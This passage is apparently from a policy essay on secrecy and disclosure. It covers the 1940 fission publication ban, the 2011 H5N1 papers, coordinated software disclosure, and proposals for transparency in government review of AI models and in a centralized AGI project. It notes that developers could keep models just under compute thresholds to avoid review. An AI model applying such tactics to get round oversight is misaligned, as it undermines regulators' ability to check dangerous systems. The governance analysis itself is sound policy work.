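Szilard tried again after war broke out in Europe. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs and found that it absorbs very few. This mattered because a reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them, and graphite, a form of carbon, was much easier to get than the alternatives. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, persuaded him to keep the figure secret. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new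 element, now known as plutonium, that could also split.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then organized a general ban. Journal editors sent papers that might be sensitive to a committee. Its members usually read them by mail and advised whether to print them. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit. In the official history, Smyth called the arrangement purely voluntary and very successful. But it had gaps. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a paper on the first step toward plutonium, and a month later the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker proposed a similar route to an explosive.

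Historians disagree about how much the ban hindered Germany. Weart wrote in 1976 that publishing Fermi's carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, which Fermi's figure would have contradicted. The German program then relied on heavy water, which it never had enough of.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) argue in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* that the Germans had better reasons to give up on graphite. A German theorist had calculated that a reactor could work only if neutron absorption by its carbon stayed below 7.8 millibarns. Bothe measured 9.2 for the best German graphite and inferred 7.5, give or take 1, for pure carbon. The modern figure for pure carbon is about 3.2, but Park and colleagues calculate that Bothe's graphite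 was at about 7.7 because it contained boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly.

Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron a few months after Bothe's experiment. By February 1942 the German army knew about the boron and judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. The Americans succeeded largely because an oil company in Pennsylvania produced an exceptionally pure raw material. Germany had nothing like it and was short of coke even for steel, and Fermi's figure would not have changed that.

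Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, conclude that Germany never started a bomb program and that its scientists never understood how a bomb would work. But they also think Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs if it had begun an all-out effort by about the middle of 1940, when Breit's ban took hold. The ban was probably not decisive, but the physicists could not have known that, and it was a sensible precaution.

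It also did little harm to public warning. A science news service had reported in February 1939 that uranium might explode in a chain reaction, so anyone could read about the danger while the measurements stayed private. Wartime censors later tried to keep the general idea out of the news as well. After the war the army asked for the release of whatever would not endanger national security, according to APS News (2024), and the *Physical Review* printed Turner's paper in 1946.

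However, withholding the papers also revealed something. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He guessed why and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build a bomb.

### The bird flu papers

In late 2011 an American advisory board had to decide what to do about two papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study human flu.

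The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity had no power to stop publication, as Epstein (2025) explains in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. It advised *Science* and *Nature* to print the papers without the details needed for misuse. Selected researchers would get the full versions, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. The public would thus learn of the danger but not the method.

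The compromise lasted about three months. Officials struggled to find a legal and practical way to share the full papers with everyone who had a good reason to read them, many of whom worked abroad. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In March the board read revised versions of the papers and changed its advice, voting unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12–6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

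Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reported that Kawaoka thought the board had come to understand the work's value to public health. Viruses already circulating in birds needed only a few more mutations to spread between mammals. A laboratory in Vietnam or Egypt that tests dead chickens can look for those mutations only if it has a list of them. If the papers had left out the list, health officials would have learned of the threat but not which mutations to watch for.

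Nobody is publicly known to have used the papers in an attack. This is weak evidence that publishing was safe, because biological attacks are rare and few people have the skill to repeat the experiments. The six members who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper may have judged the risk correctly, even though no such attack is known. It would have been better to decide before the experiments, but as Epstein notes, the United States then had no general policy on research of this kind. The rules it wrote afterwards require a review before the government funds such work, but do not cover privately funded work.

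### How software researchers warn people

People can often learn that a danger exists, how serious it is and what to do about it without learning how to cause it. Software researchers routinely do this through coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a security flaw reports it privately to the company that makes the product and sets a deadline. The company writes a repair, and then both announce the flaw.

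The deadline prevents the company from ignoring the report. The CERT Coordination Center, a clearinghouse at Carnegie Mellon University, normally publishes after 45 days whether or not a repair exists. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. If the company repairs the flaw in time, the team waits another 30 days before explaining how the flaw works, so that customers can install the repair. In July 2025 the team also began announcing, about a week after each report, which product has a flaw and when the deadline expires, without saying what the flaw is.

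A similar deadline would have suited some of the hazards in this history. In November 1974 Sandia's managers warned the government in writing that older nuclear bombs might be unsafe in a fire. If a 90-day limit had applied, the public would have learned this in February 1975 instead of 1990. An announcement that certain bombs on alert aircraft needed new safety devices, without the circuit diagrams, would have helped the Soviet Union very little.

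A software researcher can set a deadline for fixing a flaw because she is free to publish when it passes. An employee with a clearance who did the same would be threatening to commit a crime. To give agencies a similar deadline, Congress would have to let someone else, such as an inspector general or an outside panel, release a short public notice if the agency had not acted in time.

Sometimes a public warning gives the secret away. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. It would have let criminals send people to fake bank websites. Companies released repairs together on July 8, and Kaminsky asked other experts not to speculate about the flaw until he explained it a month later. But the experts knew which system was affected and could study the repairs, so one of them publicly guessed the answer within two weeks.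 Working attack code followed within days. The early warning was still worthwhile, because many networks had installed the repair by then.

A warning without details is most dangerous when it narrows the search to a small area and searching takes little effort. AI reduces that effort. When the NSA announced in December 2026 that AI companies had found weaknesses in encryption, it withheld the methods, but every other developer with a capable model learned that there were weaknesses to find.

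Coordinated disclosure also assumes that a repair is possible. Nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in 90 days, or recall an AI model that thousands of people have downloaded. In such cases it may be right to tell only the people who can prepare, at least at first. Someone outside the agency should decide when to tell the public, because the agency will usually find a reason to wait.

### Proposals for openness

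The table lists eight proposals for limiting secrecy, each with a past failure it might have prevented or shortened. The first three concern the government's review of AI models, and the others would apply to any secret program.

| Proposal | Failure it might have addressed | Cost to security |
|---|---|---|
| Published thresholds | The order against Anthropic's Fable 5, which came without public criteria | Companies could keep models just below the line |
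| Fixed review periods | The open-ended limit on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Time could run out on a dangerous model |
| Yearly statistics | The unnamed models that officials reportedly rejected | Rivals might guess what to look for |
| Cleared outside evaluators | Sandia's long campaign over unsafe bombs | More people who could leak or spy |
| No classification of safety incidents | Fallout from the Trinity test | An incident could reveal a secret site or test |
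| Unclassified summaries of reports to Congress | The NSA's collection of phone records | Targets might change how they communicate |
| Public-interest defence | Daniel Ellsberg's trial, where he could not explain his motives | Weaker deterrence, and a risk of revealing more secrets in court |
| Secrecy that lapses unless renewed | The main plutonium report, secret for 21 years | Staff time, and the occasional mistaken release |

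### Rules for the review of AI models

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the consultant De Mooy (2026) sets out a test for the unpublished framework the government uses to review new models. A developer, a customer or a member of Congress should be able to find out which models it covers, how long a review can last, who gets early access, how a company can appeal and what the public will learn. De Mooy accepts that the government should review powerful models and keep its test methods secret, but she argues that secrecy should not extend to "the existence, duration, or outcome of the process itself".

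Export rules are a precedent for published thresholds. For decades the government has announced which encryption key lengths and computer speeds require a license, while keeping its own assessments classified. AI thresholds are usually based on the amount of computation used in training, set at 10²⁶ operations in several American proposals and 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act. De Mooy considers this measure useful only for a first screening. A company can train a model just under the threshold and then make it much more capable with methods that use less computation, so she would also have officials publish which kinds of abilities trigger a review.

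De Mooy would set a maximum length for reviews, after which the company could release its model. Officials who wanted to delay the release further would have to name the law that allowed it and give written reasons. This also seems a reasonable protection for security, because a government with evidence of a grave danger should be able to write it down, even if it has to black out parts.

The yearly statistics would include the number of models reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Because so few companies build such models, readers might work out which one had failed, and a competitor might start looking for the same ability. The government could reduce that risk by naming only a broad category, such as cyberattacks. De Mooy also wants consequences if officials fail to report. They would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures would force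 Congress to decide whether to renew the review.

Some of these measures are in bills. According to De Mooy, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security tests, and it uses the 10²⁶ threshold. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees, rather than the public, when it receives a report of a serious incident.

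The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that presidents may need a temporary power to restrict a model, and that any such restriction should come with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It describes two other bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at parts of this approach. In August 2026, all four bills were still proposals.

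### Rules for secret programs in general

Giving outside evaluators clearances has worked before, as when Sidney Drell's panel backed Sandia's engineers in 1990. But a clearance can also keep an expert from speaking out, as reportedly happened with cryptographers in December 2026. Evaluators would need an advance agreement that they could publish a short conclusion in their own words, even if the agency objected.

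The Pentagon already follows something like a rule against hiding safety incidents. It normally refuses to confirm or deny that nuclear weapons are at a particular place, but after an accident its policy is to confirm their presence if public safety requires it. A law could extend this to other secret programs. Officials would have to disclose that an incident had happened, who was at risk and what precautions to take, but could keep the technical cause secret. Even a bare notice about the Green Run might have alerted Soviet analysts, but a notice about the Trinity test would have harmed secrecy much less because residents could see the flash.

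Summaries of secret reports help only if they are honest. After the Windscale fire, outsiders could not check the government's summary for thirty years. Someone who did not run the program should therefore write the summary or certify that it is fair.

The Tshwane Principles and the Law Commission's proposals for Britain both call for a public-interest defence. Tulsi Gabbard, then a member of the US Congress, introduced a bill in 2020 to let people charged under the Espionage Act use this defence, but it never came to a vote. Such a defence would help most if it required people to try an official channel first, unless the danger was immediate. Jurors might still have to judge the harm done by a leak without seeing all the secret evidence.

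When secrecy expires unless officials renew it, renewal easily becomes a habit, as it did with the NSA's phone records program. An official other than the one who imposed the secrecy should have to approve each renewal. Secrecy periods could be short for AI, because competitors are likely to match most abilities within a year or so, but would have to be much longer for bomb designs, which stay dangerous.

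### Safeguards inside a government AI project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposed seven safeguards in case the government takes over the most advanced AI work. The first would require technical staff to report dangerous abilities to the project's leaders. Urgent reports could travel through a system like CRITIC, which the government set up in 1959 for critical intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. An employee who disagreed with a decision could take it to a panel, ideally of experts outside her chain of command, which would have to resolve the disagreement. Someone else could speak for her to keep her anonymous.

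Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, though longer halts would need approval from more senior people. A civilian board of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, would have to approve each major step after the developers had shown that it was safe. Separate teams would audit the project and estimate its risks. Other safeguards cover intelligence on foreign projects, ways to verify international agreements, and limits on using AI to do the research.

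Bob Peurifoy would have had a much easier time at Sandia with a panel that had to answer him and a board that could overrule the Air Force. The main security risk is that a foreign agent on the staff could halt the work by pretending to be worried. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges this and suggests a weaker version, in which staff would request a halt and a review team would quickly decide whether to grant it.

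These safeguards would carry warnings up to the project's leaders but seldom out to the public. The main exception is an existing law that requires the Pentagon's inspector general to report to Congress twice a year. The reports become public within 60 days, without material that would threaten national security. If the project stopped because its models had become too dangerous, Hastings-Woodhouse's plan is for the United States to tell China that it had paused, ideally with evidence of the danger, and seek a treaty. The plan does not include an announcement to Americans, who might learn of the danger after the Chinese government did.
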